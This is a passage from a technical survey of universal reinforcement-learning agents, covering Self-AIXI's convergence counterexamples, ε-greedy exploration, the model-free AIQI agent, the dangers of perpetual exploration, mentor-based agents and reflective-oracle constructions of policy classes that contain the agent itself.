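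The difference matters in the trap. After either opening, π_S plays the rest of the episode optimally, and its current action doesn't affect later episodes. A deviation therefore leaves π_S no further from the optimum than its usual action does. So π_S is sensible off-policy, with α = 0, but never improves. The theorem about ξ also fails if we read its assumption literally.

The example violates the condition when values are computed under ζ. Within the episode, ζ's value is optimal after a first "up", but after a first "down" it is 0.28 when the optimal value is 1, a gap of 0.72. Using π_S's values throughout does not fix the proof, because the one-step gap then does not vanish. Under π_S, a first "down" is worth 1, while the agent's own choice is worth 0.4.

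The argument is valid if the condition applies to ζ. The self-model must then be about as good after actions the agent avoids as after those it takes, although the agent's experience contains no evidence about what follows the avoided actions.

### Wyeth's criticism

Wyeth had already objected that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and illustrated this with an example suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent wants to move from one island to another, but would much rather stay than drown. It could easily swim across, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. The optimal policy is to jump in and swim, but an agent that is unsure whether it would swim may never jump, and so never find out. In Wyeth's view, the off-policy condition amounts to the agent knowing in advance that it would swim.

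Wyeth also notes that Catt and colleagues require the policy class to contain π_S but give no example of such a class. This is the less serious objection, because one can be built using reflective oracles, a theoretical device for machines that reason about one another.

AIXI has a similar weakness, since it may avoid exploring in case the environment contains traps. Wyeth finds the problem more jarring in Self-AIXI because one could build an agent that trusts itself by letting it plan all its later actions. However, such an agent could not anticipate interference with those actions. Wyeth's example is a robot at a nuclear disaster site whose hardware malfunctions in high-radiation rooms. If the robot plans like AIXI, it keeps returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

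Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a more transparent one called self-trust. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent gives probability at least 1 − δ to the hypothesis that combines the true environment with its own true policy. Wyeth claimed to prove that the agent is then nearly optimal if δ is small enough. Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated and has marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

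The trap example supports this doubt. Its environment is deterministic and known, and the agent can give its own policy a weight of 0.999 or more, but that weight falls to zero when the agent evaluates "down" as its first action.

### A counterexample for every planning depth

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that neither a universal class of policies nor a deeper search is enough to prevent such traps in general (Theorem C.24). For any fixed planning depth k, there are a computable environment and a universal reference machine for which an agent that plans k steps ahead never converges to the optimal planner. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1.

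The environment again has two actions, "up" and "down". "Up" gives a reward of R as long as every action so far has been "up". "Down" gives a reward of 1 if it completes a run of at least k + 1 "down" actions. Otherwise the reward is 0. R lies between γ^(k+1) and γ^k.

With k = 1, γ = 0.9 and R = 0.85, going "up" forever has a value of 0.85. Switching to "down" forever gives no reward for one step and then 1 at every later step, for a value of 0.9, so the optimal planner switches. But if the self-model predicts "up" after a first "down", the agent expects no reward for the "down" or for the "up" that follows, since the unbroken run of "up" actions is over. Even with the maximum reward from then on, the value would be 0.9² = 0.81, so Self-AIXI stays with "up". It gets 0.85 per step forever, whereas the optimal planner gets 1 at every step after the first.

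With a larger k, the agent can plan k "down" actions itself, but the reward only arrives with the next one, which the self-model chooses. The self-model also never learns to reproduce this search, which would extend the planning depth, because the agent never takes the sequence of "down" actions it would have to learn from.

The reference machine has to keep the self-model pessimistic. It gives very short programs to the policy that always goes "up", so this policy gets nearly all the prior weight. But a single "down" would rule this policy out and leave the others to determine the prediction. So for nearly every other program, the machine also has a "reverting" version, which behaves like the original until the history contains k "down" actions in a row and goes "up" from then on. The reverting version is several bits shorter than the original, so it gets more weight. For the self-model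 to predict "up" with probability at least 0.99, the construction uses a difference of eight bits, which gives the reverting version at least 256 times the weight of the original. After k "down" actions in a row, the remaining policies therefore together predict "up" with near certainty.

The same machine gives nearly all the weight in ξ to the true environment, so the agent knows the rules almost perfectly and fails only because of its beliefs about itself. AIXI with the same machine has the same beliefs about the environment, but it goes "down" and gets the full reward. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, by contrast, traps AIXI with a false belief about the environment.

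The proof relies on a contrived reference machine, so it does not show that Self-AIXI fails on machines people would consider natural. But Catt and colleagues expected trouble only from exotic environment classes, whereas this proof uses a broad universal class with an odd prior over policies.

### The self-optimizing theorem

Catt and colleagues also prove that Self-AIXI is self-optimizing. Their theorem has the same form as AIXI's, with its sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … that approach the optimum in every environment, but it adds an assumption about the self-model:

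V^ζ_ξ(h) ≥ V^π_t_ξ(h) − ε_t for every time t and history h, with ε_t tending to zero

AIXI needs no such assumption, because no policy has a higher value in ξ than AIXI does. For Self-AIXI, the assumption replaces search by requiring the self-model to be almost as good in ξ as policies that are nearly optimal everywhere. Self-AIXI is at least as good as its self-model, so the conclusion follows without the off-policy condition. In the trap, the assumption fails because ζ is worth 0.4 per episode and the optimal policy is worth 1. Catt and colleagues concede that they have not found interesting classes in which all the theorem's assumptions hold at once.

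### Exploration as a repair

Kim and Lee criticize the 2023 proof for its unjustified assumptions and suggest a small change to the agent, known as ε-greedy exploration. With probability 1 − τ, the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. Every action then has a probability of at least τ/|A| at every step, where |A| is the number of actions.

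The change limits how wrong the self-model can be about paths that the agent has not tried. Let ν be the true environment. If ξ and ζ both have a grain of truth, their joint forecast of the future merges with the truth, so at some point the total variation distance between the two falls below any chosen β and stays there. Averaged over the agent's own possible continuations, the error in its Q-values is then at most 2β. Now consider any particular plan for the next n actions. The agent follows this plan by chance with probability at least (τ/|A|)^n, so the plan contributes at least that share to the average. The error along the plan, averaged over the percepts, is therefore less than

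2β · (τ/|A|)^(−n)

For τ = 0.1 and two actions, this bound grows by a factor of 20 with each step, so for a three-step plan it is 8,000 times 2β. But this factor is fixed for a given plan length, so the bound still tends to zero as β does. Without exploration, τ is zero and the bound does not cover paths the agent avoids.

Kim and Lee then return to the inequality at the centre of the 2023 proof. In the true environment, the agent's total gap is at most its one-step gap plus γ times the expected total gap after the action for which its Q-value falls furthest short of the optimal one. Catt and colleagues needed the off-policy condition to control the last term. Kim and Lee instead apply the inequality to that term again, and repeat this L times:

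total gap ≤ g₀ + γ g₁ + γ² g₂ + … + γ^(L−1) g_(L−1) + γ^L

Here g_l is the expected one-step gap l steps along the path of worst actions. The total gap remaining at the end of the chain is at most 1 and has weight γ^L. The agent may hardly ever follow the paths where the one-step gaps occur, but the bound on untried plans still applies, so each g_l is less than 4β · (τ/|A|)^(−(l+1)) + 2τ, where 2τ accounts for the value lost by acting at random.

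For any fixed L, the terms with β go to zero over time. A large L also makes γ^L negligible, which leaves a limit of 2τ/(1 − γ). A small enough τ therefore brings the agent within any desired ε of the optimum.

In the two-step example, let τ = 0.1, and let the policy class contain the exploring agent's own policy alongside σ. Even while the agent still prefers to open with "up", it opens with "down" in 5% of episodes. Considering a first "down" no longer rules out its own policy. If the odds in favour of that policy are 1,000 to 1, they fall only to 100 to 1, because σ opens with "down" ten times as often. After a first "down" the agent goes "down" again 95% of the time, so once ζ has learned this, p is 0.95 and

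Q(down) = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96

Q(up) is 0.39, slightly less than before because the agent sometimes gets the second step wrong. The agent now opens with "down" and gets about 0.93 per episode. The remaining loss of 0.07 comes from its random actions.

Kim and Lee show that ε-greedy Self-AIXI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, where ε depends on τ, provided that the environment class contains the true environment and the policy class contains the agent's own policy. They also show that any policy with this property eventually comes within ε of AIXI's value in ξ. In the true environment, the exploring agent can overtake AIXI. AIXI is deterministic, and Lattimore and Hutter's result implies that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for every ε below 1/4. In the earlier example with actions A and B, AIXI could settle on A forever, whereas an agent that explores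 will eventually try B.

The counterexamples rule out a general convergence theorem for the original agent, which does not explore. The agent may still converge for particular classes and priors. Kim and Lee's proof does not show whether it does, because the proof's bound on untried paths becomes infinite as τ goes to zero.

The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long convergence takes. With γ = 0.9 and two actions, τ = 0.004 and L = 44 are enough to eventually bring the agent within 0.1 of the optimum. But the error bound for a 44-step plan contains the factor 500⁴⁴, or about 10¹¹⁹, so the proof guarantees nothing until the agent's forecasts along its own path are accurate to more than a hundred decimal places.

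Random actions are also dangerous where mistakes are permanent. On Wyeth's island, the exploring agent would eventually jump into the water and discover that it can swim, but it could also sink by accident. Sinking would not prevent it from being asymptotically optimal.

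## AIQI: predicting returns without a model of the environment

Self-AIXI avoids AIXI's search, but it still needs the mixture environment ξ to estimate the value of its actions. Kim and Lee's agent AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) removes this need by directly predicting how much reward will follow each action. It takes the action with the highest prediction and never has to predict an observation. Such methods are called model-free, and they dominate practical reinforcement learning. The earlier agents with optimality guarantees in general environments were all model-based, and Catt, among others, had listed finding a model-free one as an open problem.

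### Returns

The return at a given step is the discounted sum of the rewards that the agent actually goes on to collect. The Q-value of an action is the expected return after taking it. A full return takes forever to observe, so AIQI counts only the first H rewards:

R = (1 − γ) · [ r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H ]

The missing rewards have a total weight of γ^H, so leaving them out changes the return by at most that much. AIQI then rounds R down to a multiple of 1/M, which leaves M possible values. With γ = 0.9 and H = 3, for example, the rewards 1, 0, 1 give a return of 0.1 × (1 + 0.81) = 0.181, and rounding with M = 100 gives 0.18.

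The rounding keeps the number of possible returns small. Without it, if each reward is 0 or 1, the 2⁶⁶ possible reward sequences over 66 steps could each have a different discounted sum.

*Compress and Control* (Veness, Bellemare and colleagues, 2014) had already turned value estimation into a prediction problem of this sort. Its program learns which game states tend to precede each possible return, using a data compressor or a similar statistical model. It then applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each return in the current state. With the best model they tried, the program learned to play the Atari game Pong almost perfectly. When they used the same model to simulate the game for a tree search, the agent never scored above −14, on a scale from −21 to 21. Errors in a learned model tend to build up over a long simulation, and predicting the return directly avoids this. Veness and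 colleagues thought it too early to draw general conclusions from the comparison.

Their convergence proof covers only the evaluation of a fixed policy in a finite Markov decision process, so it does not apply to the program that played Pong, whose policy changed as it learned. They also left open whether their method had any formal connection to AIXI.

### The delay problem

The agent can't compute a return until it has received every reward in that return. Suppose H = 3 and the agent is about to act at step 10. It has seen the rewards up to step 9, so it can compute the return for step 7, which uses the rewards of steps 7, 8 and 9. The returns for steps 8 and 9 are still incomplete.

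In a Markov decision process, the program can wait a few steps before learning from each state. The delay is harder to handle in AIQI, which predicts from the whole history. AIQI can't just write each return into the history next to its action and use a Bayesian sequence predictor to predict the next one, because the predictor needs all the earlier entries and the last H − 1 returns are always missing.

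Kim and Lee solve this by inserting a return only at every Nth step, with N at least H. For H = 3 and N = 5, the prediction at step 10 uses a history with returns inserted at step 5 and every fifth step before it. The return for step 5 depends only on rewards up to step 7, so it is known by step 10. The prediction at step 11 uses returns at steps 6 and 1. The method uses N separate predictors in rotation, one for each remainder when the step number is divided by N.

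The inserted returns add no information, because the agent could compute them from the rewards in the history. The agent uses them as the correct answers when it scores each predictor with Bayes' rule.

### The algorithm

A return-predictor φ gives a probability for each of the M possible returns, based on a history with inserted returns and the action under consideration. Each of the N predictors is a Bayesian mixture ψ of many return-predictors:

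ψ(z | h, a) = Σ_φ ω(φ | h) · φ(z | h, a)

When a return becomes available, Bayes' rule updates the weights as it does in ξ and ζ, using the history and action from the step to which the return belongs. At every step AIQI does the following:

1. For each action a, it uses the predictor whose turn it is to compute the expected return, Q̂(h, a) = Σ_z z · ψ(z | h, a).
2. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest Q̂. Otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random.
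3. It adds the action and the resulting percept to the history.

In the two-step example from the earlier sections, "up" gives 0.2, and "down" gives 1 only after another "down". AIQI can learn to go "down" twice without planning or representing this rule. Random exploration sometimes produces a first "down", and the agent then learns from the returns that a second "down" is better than "up". Once it regularly goes "down" the second time, the total after a first "down" rises from 0.2 to 1. This is more than the 0.4 that follows a first "up", so AIQI switches its first action to "down" as well.

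"Model-free" describes what AIQI has to predict. A return-predictor in the mixture may still work by simulating an environment, and many will if the class contains all computable return-predictors.

### The optimality theorem

AIQI needs its own version of the grain-of-truth condition. For each of the N predictors, the class must contain the true distribution of returns in the environment when AIQI is acting. This distribution depends on AIQI's policy, which depends on the predictors. Reflective oracles make it possible to construct a class that meets the condition.

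Given this condition, Kim and Lee prove (Theorem 4.6) that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε > 0 if its parameters meet four requirements. The table lists these requirements for ε = 0.1.

| Parameter | Requirement | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate τ | at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Number of return levels M | at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
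| Return length H | smallest H with γ^H at most ε(1 − γ)/10 | 66 | 917 |
| Period N | at least H + log_γ(ε/5) | 104 | 1,307 |

The proof divides ε equally among five sources of lost value: random actions, rounding, the rewards after step H, the end of the proof's lookahead, and the remaining error of the predictors. At ε = 0.1, each may reduce the value by at most 0.02. Only the predictors' error shrinks as the agent learns.

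The proof requires N to exceed H because of the lookahead. As with ε-greedy Self-AIXI, the proof follows a chain of one-step gaps along a path that the agent may hardly ever take, so it has to bound the predictors' errors at future steps using only what the agent knows now. This works for a future step only if the predictor for that step already has all its earlier returns. In the example with H = 3 and N = 5, the agent at step 10 has them for steps 11 and 12, but for step 13 it would need the return of step 8, which is still incomplete. In general, the lookahead extends N − H steps beyond the current one. With N = H, the chain would stop after one link and leave a possible gap of γ, or 0.9, which is useless as a bound. With N = 104, the chain has 39 links and the possible gap shrinks to 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. Kim and Lee nevertheless set N = H in their experiments.

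Choosing an action takes little computation once the predictions are available. With two actions and 1,000 return levels, AIQI combines 2,000 probabilities per step, whereas an expectimax tree over the same 66 steps, with two actions and two percepts, has about 5 × 10³⁹ leaves. Obtaining the probabilities is harder, and no program can compute them exactly if the class contains every computable return-predictor. Learning is also slow, because each of the 104 predictors receives only one return every 104 steps. After 10,000 steps, each has received about 96 returns, which can take 1,000 different values.

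Like the result for ε-greedy Self-AIXI, the theorem gives no rate of learning. With two actions, exploration alone produces a particular 39-step plan with probability about 10⁻¹²⁹, and the proof requires the total variation distance between forecasts and truth to be about that small.

The result extends to several interacting agents. For each agent, the others are part of its environment. If every agent is an AIQI agent with a grain of truth about the environment it faces, each eventually plays within ε of its best response to the others. Kim and Lee conclude that the group converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, a state in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy alone.

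### Where AIQI has the advantage over AIXI

As a deterministic policy, AIXI cannot match Theorem 4.6 for ε below 1/4 in the class of Lattimore and Hutter's theorem.

Random policies escape this because a value is an average over the agent's random choices. In Lattimore and Hutter's environment, where "up" gives ½ and "down" gives 0, a deterministic agent about to try a long run of "down" has a value close to zero at that moment, while an agent that will try it with probability 0.001 has a value of almost ½. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) add in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that a random policy can let its exploration probability go to zero and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t. Their agent Inq satisfies the strong criterion, which allows no gap of ε, but it is model-based because it decides when to explore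 by estimating how much it would learn about which environment it is in.

Theorem 4.6 also holds for a constant γ, and Kim and Lee extend it to discounts that fall faster than geometrically. The positive result for AIXI in ergodic Markov decision processes, by contrast, requires a horizon that keeps growing.

AIXI is Bayes-optimal from the first step, whereas AIQI comes within ε of AIXI's value in ξ only in the limit and may first perform badly for an arbitrarily long time.

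### Histories that another policy produced

AIXI is self-optimizing whenever some policy is, even if another policy produced the history. Kim and Lee prove in Theorem 4.10 that AIQI lacks this property. The returns in a history depend on the policy that was acting, so AIQI learns what that policy's actions were worth when the same policy also made the later choices.

A small case of their counterexample uses two-step episodes with γ = 0.5 and a reward only at the end of each episode. Playing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, playing 1 and then another action gives 0, and any other first action leads to 0.2. Suppose the policy that produced the history chose its first action at random, and after a first 1 it played 1 again only 10% of the time. The average reward after a first 1 was then 0.1, compared with 0.2 after other first actions, and AIQI predicts this correctly. If AIQI takes over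 at the start of an episode, it therefore nearly always chooses one of the other actions and gets 0.2. Its value at takeover is at least 0.175 below the optimum, however long the recorded history. AIXI, which is given the rules in this example, would play 1 twice straight away because it plans its own second action.

AIQI can recover if it stays in control. Exploration gives every finite sequence of actions a positive probability, so AIQI could have produced the inherited history itself. Theorem 4.6 therefore still applies if its conditions hold. But recovery may take a very long time. Suppose the predictor averages past results, and the record contains 10,000 episodes that began with action 1 and earned 0.1 on average. AIQI needs 1,250 successful episodes of its own to raise this average to 0.2. With τ = 0.001 and two actions, it begins with action 1 in one episode out of 2,000, so this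 takes about 2.5 million episodes.

In a talk on the paper, Kim listed temporal-difference learning as future work and connected it to the self-optimizing property. Temporal-difference methods estimate value from the value estimates at later steps instead of from complete returns. Some of them could assign a first action of 1 the value of the best second action, regardless of which second action the earlier policy took.

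### The cost of exploring forever

AIQI never stops taking random actions, and it picks them without regard to danger. Suppose one of two actions is fatal at every step, meaning that all later rewards are 0. With τ = 0.001, even an AIQI agent that always prefers the safe action takes the fatal one with a probability of 0.0005 per step. It survives for 2,000 steps on average, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is below 1%. If death requires three particular actions in a row, the average survival time rises to about 8 billion steps.

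Such an agent still satisfies Theorem 4.6, because after the fatal action its value and the best achievable value are both zero. Regret measured from the first step would include the loss. Lattimore and Hutter considered this problem an unavoidable consequence of learning in environments with traps.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that the danger extends beyond crude random exploration. They define an event, such as the agent's destruction, as remaining accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed computable plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then with probability one any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call an agent incapacitated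 if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, because for an advanced agent in the real world this would mean a great loss of ability.

The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often. Suppose it tried some plan only n times. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the plan has been carried out n + 1 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent never discovers the difference, so it stays below the optimum in that environment, which contradicts its optimality. If each attempt at some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most 0.99^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

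The argument assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal rewards forever, because if it did, the agent could safely stop exploring. The argument also concerns exact optimality, whereas AIQI guarantees only ε-optimality. But the conclusion applies to AIQI even without the assumption about rewards, because AIQI constantly explores at random and so carries out every plan of fixed length infinitely often if the situation for that plan keeps recurring.

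Reducing τ over time would not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t may fail to learn about opportunities that appear only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its exploration probabilities at those steps add up to 1, so on average it explores at only one of them. Inq avoids this failure by exploring according to what it expects to learn, but the theorem also applies to Inq.

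AIXI may survive because it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider stopping reasonable, given their theorem. In their example, one action always gives a reward of ½, while another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or possibly 0 forever. If a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.9 tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, it never tries it again. It would miss rewards that begin at step 5,000, whereas AIQI would eventually find them.

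Cohen and colleagues propose leaving exploration to a mentor, who might be human. Their agent, Mentee, hands control to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea with a variant of AIXI. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward. After a long period of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. At step one million this probability is 1%, and with γ = 0.9 each random handover lasts about 23 steps. Unlike Theorem 4.6, the paper's result includes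 a rate. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). But the agent only has to match its mentors, so it may never find a better strategy that none of them would try.

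## Hypothesis classes that contain the agent itself

The convergence proofs for Self-AIXI and AIQI assume that the agent's hypothesis class contains its own behaviour. AIXI does not need this assumption because it predicts only percepts, and the environment that produces them does not depend on the agent's mixture ξ, so a computable environment is enough. As Wyeth and Hutter point out, AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its class, but it never has to predict its own actions.

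A self-predicting agent needs a hypothesis class that contains its own policy. In Self-AIXI, that policy depends on the self-model ζ, and therefore on which class of policies is chosen for ζ.

### A policy that contradicts the self-model

Suppose there are two actions and a program can compute ζ. A second program can then compute ζ's prediction at each step and take the action with the lower probability. This contrarian policy is computable, but it cannot be in the class. ζ gives each action the policy takes a probability of at most 1/2, so it gives the first 11 actions together a probability of at most 1/2048. If the policy were in the class with a weight of 1/1024, that joint probability would have to be at least 1/1024. Any other positive weight leads to the same contradiction after enough steps, so a computable self-model always leaves out some computable policy.

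Self-AIXI can become this contrarian when an opponent runs a copy of its self-model ζ and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the less likely action, and 0 otherwise. If γ = 0.5 and the agent knows these rules, the less likely action is worth at least 0.5 because of its immediate reward. The other action is worth at most 0.25, since actions drawn from ζ would earn at most half of the later rewards on average. Self-AIXI therefore contradicts its self-model at every step. It receives the full reward, but ζ never learns to predict the agent's actions, and the agent never expects more than half of the later rewards.

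A larger class does not solve the problem. If ζ averages over all computable policies, no program can compute ζ, so the contrarian is no longer computable and the class need not contain it. But Self-AIXI's own policy also depends on ζ, so it may fall outside the class for the same reason.

### Why adding the policy by hand fails

Working out the agent's policy and then adding it to the class can change the policy. Suppose ζ gives a first "up" a probability of 0.6, so the agent opens with "down" against this opponent. Adding the agent's policy with a weight of 0.2, and scaling the other weights by 0.8, lowers the probability of "up" to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. "Up" is now the less likely action, so the agent opens with "up" and no longer follows the added policy. Adding the new policy changes the mixture again.

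Some small classes do contain the agent's policy, like the two-policy class in the trap example. Game theorists have known of others since 1993, when Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the grain-of-truth condition for players who learn about one another in repeated games. In their example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed step or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. A player who is unsure which of these strategies the opponent follows does best with a strategy from the same class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, because the best response then falls outside the class.

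For more than two decades, researchers found only small classes of this kind, and they proved in several ways that a class cannot have certain desirable properties all at once. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) provided the idea that led to a larger class, though the paper itself dealt with games played once. Leike and colleagues (2016) used that idea to build a class that contains every computable policy as well as the best responses to beliefs over the class. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 authors, later extended the construction to Self-AIXI. They also concede that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply a proof.

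### What a reflective oracle answers

Two programs cannot predict each other by simulation, because the first would simulate the second, which would simulate the first, and neither would finish. Such prediction therefore seems to need an oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query for answers they could not compute themselves. According to Fallenstein and colleagues, a halting oracle, which reveals whether an ordinary program ever stops, lets a program predict ordinary programs, but in general not other programs that use the halting oracle.

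A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. The programs may also toss coins, so their outputs have probabilities. A query consists of a program T, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p. For a program that always finishes, the rules are:

- If the probability is greater than p, the oracle answers "yes".
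- If the probability is less than p, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any fixed chance of "yes".

The third rule removes the contradiction. Consider a program that queries the oracle about itself with p = 1/2, then outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, so the correct answer would be "no". If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so the correct answer would be "yes". An oracle that answered "yes" 70% of the time would also be wrong, because the program would output 1 with probability 0.3, and the oracle must always answer "no" when the probability is below 1/2. The only consistent oracle answers "yes" with probability 1/2, because the program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

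A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's output probability to within a millionth in 20 queries, by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. But it cannot establish that the probability is exactly 1/2, which it would need to know to create a contradiction.

The oracle must also handle programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never finishes. The oracle may then treat the probability of 1 as any fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5, in effect dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. Every program therefore defines a proper probability distribution, so all the policies in the class can be listed.

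*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* criticizes this feature because programs that never finish add arbitrary amounts to the mixture but nothing to Solomonoff's. The paper constructs an alternative oracle that answers questions about the mixture itself and leaves the missing probability out. But all agents that use this oracle must share one prior, and they can make only a limited number of queries per action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

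### Why such an oracle exists

The rules are circular because the correct answers depend on what the programs do, which in turn depends on the answers. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one consistent set of answers exists. An oracle can be written as a table of the probability of answering "yes" to each query. Any table determines how the programs behave, and that behaviour determines which tables are correct. A reflective oracle is a fixed point, meaning a table that is correct for the behaviour it produces.

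For the program that does the opposite, the only relevant entry is the probability q of "yes", and the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. The correct entry is 1 if q is below 1/2, 0 if q is above 1/2, and anything from 0 to 1 if q is exactly 1/2. A graph of correct entries against q therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom. The vertical part crosses the diagonal, where the correct entry equals q, at its midpoint. If the oracle had to give a definite answer at the threshold, the graph would have a gap there instead and would never meet the diagonal.

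Kakutani's fixed-point theorem generalizes this picture. It applies if the set of correct tables is never empty, contains every average of two of its members, and has a graph without missing boundary points. Because there are infinitely many queries, the proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem. The proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one, and there can be more than one.

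### Why the oracle must break ties

To choose between two actions, an agent with access to the oracle can estimate their values as precisely as it likes. If the values are equal, however, no finite precision will reveal this, and the agent could go on comparing them forever. The solution is to let the oracle choose. For actions a and b with values V(a) and V(b), the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

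(V(a) − V(b) + 1) / 2

and queries whether this probability is greater than 1/2. Values of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.55, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes a. Equal values give exactly 1/2, so the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each one in turn with the best so far.

Either action would do in a tie, but a fixed rule such as "take a" can fail if others are predicting how the agent breaks ties. Suppose an opponent draws a prediction from the agent's true policy, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if its action differs from the prediction. If the agent always went "up" in a tie, the opponent would always predict "up", and "down" would be better, so there would be no tie. The situation is consistent only if the agent goes "up" half the time. The oracle's random answers produce this behaviour. Leike and colleagues note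 that deterministic optimal policies always exist, but that programs with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute them.

### A class that contains its own mixture

Wyeth and colleagues define their class as all policies that a program can compute with access to one fixed reflective oracle. The class contains every computable policy. They show in Theorem 20 that it also contains a self-model ζ that dominates every policy in the class, just as Solomonoff's M dominates all computable sources.

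The program for ζ uses the oracle to estimate the probabilities given by the policies it averages, rather than simulating those policies, and then adds the estimates up according to the policies' weights. This is harder with Solomonoff-style weights, which a program can only approximate from below and which add up to less than 1. Updating these weights requires dividing by ζ's own past predictions. The program gets those predictions by querying the oracle about itself, which is possible because a program can contain its own description.

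The class can now include the contrarian policy, which asks the oracle whether ζ gives "up" a probability greater than 1/2 and chooses "up" only if the answer is no. Suppose ζ gives this policy a weight of 1/1024. By the log-loss bound, encoding the policy's actions with ζ then takes on average at most 10 bits more than encoding them with the policy's own distribution. Each step where the policy chooses the less likely action under ζ with certainty adds at least one bit to this excess, so the expected number of such steps is at most ten. At all other steps, ζ gives "up" a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle's random answer decides the action.

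Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can produce exact ties, which may otherwise seem too unlikely to happen so often. The oracle divides the missing probability of programs that never finish, and how it does so affects the exact values in the mixture.

The random policies are also why one of the earlier impossibility results, John Nachbar's theorem, does not apply. The theorem assumes that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the random policy takes with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues give a policy without such a counterpart. At step t, it queries the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of what that program would do. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one disagrees with this policy at some step.

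### Finding an oracle in the limit

Limit-computability is weaker than ordinary computability. It requires only that a program's guesses eventually converge, while ordinary computability also lets the user request a precision and know when the program has reached it.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their algorithm lists all possible queries and builds a table of answers in stages. At stage k, the table covers the first k queries, and each entry is a multiple of 2^(−k). The algorithm runs the programs in these queries for k steps and checks whether their outputs already contradict the table. If they do not, it moves to stage k + 1, where it adds a query and may adjust each earlier entry by at most 2^(−k−1). If every possible extension leads to a contradiction, it goes back and tries a different table.

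Because a reflective oracle exists, at least one series of tables continues forever without contradiction. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm can revise its choice at that stage only finitely many times. The entries therefore converge to those of a reflective oracle.

This also implies that reflective oracles cannot solve the halting problem in general. If they could, a program could use one to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about itself, without querying it at the threshold, and then do the opposite with certainty, recreating the contradiction.

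### Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues use this construction to supply the policy class missing from Catt and colleagues' paper. They also define Self-AIXI slightly more generally, because ζ can be any dominant member of a policy class and ξ any dominant member of an environment class, and neither needs to be an explicit weighted average. The agent still takes an action with the highest Q-value under ζ and ξ.

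Theorem 30 uses the oracle only for policies. It assumes that the environment class has a dominant member ξ whose predictions an ordinary program can estimate to any requested precision. The oracle-based policy class then contains both a dominant self-model ζ and a version of Self-AIXI that uses ζ and ξ. But such a ξ cannot cover all computable environments. The contrarian argument applies to percepts too, since a computable environment could keep producing percepts to which ξ assigns low probability. Wyeth and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat less interesting" because of this restriction.

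Theorem 31 removes the restriction by giving policies and environments the same oracle. The oracle must distinguish programs that output actions from programs that output percepts, so that it assigns missing probability to the right kind of output. The environment class then contains every computable environment, and the policy class contains a version of Self-AIXI for any dominant policy ζ and dominant environment ξ in their respective classes. The true environment need not use the oracle.

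Both theorems assume finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and a discount that a program can estimate, such as a constant rational γ. They also assume a version of Self-AIXI in which the oracle breaks ties, and other tie-breaking rules may produce a policy outside the class. The theorems establish the grain of truth, but the trap example showed that this is not enough for convergence to AIXI.

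### Comparison with AIXI

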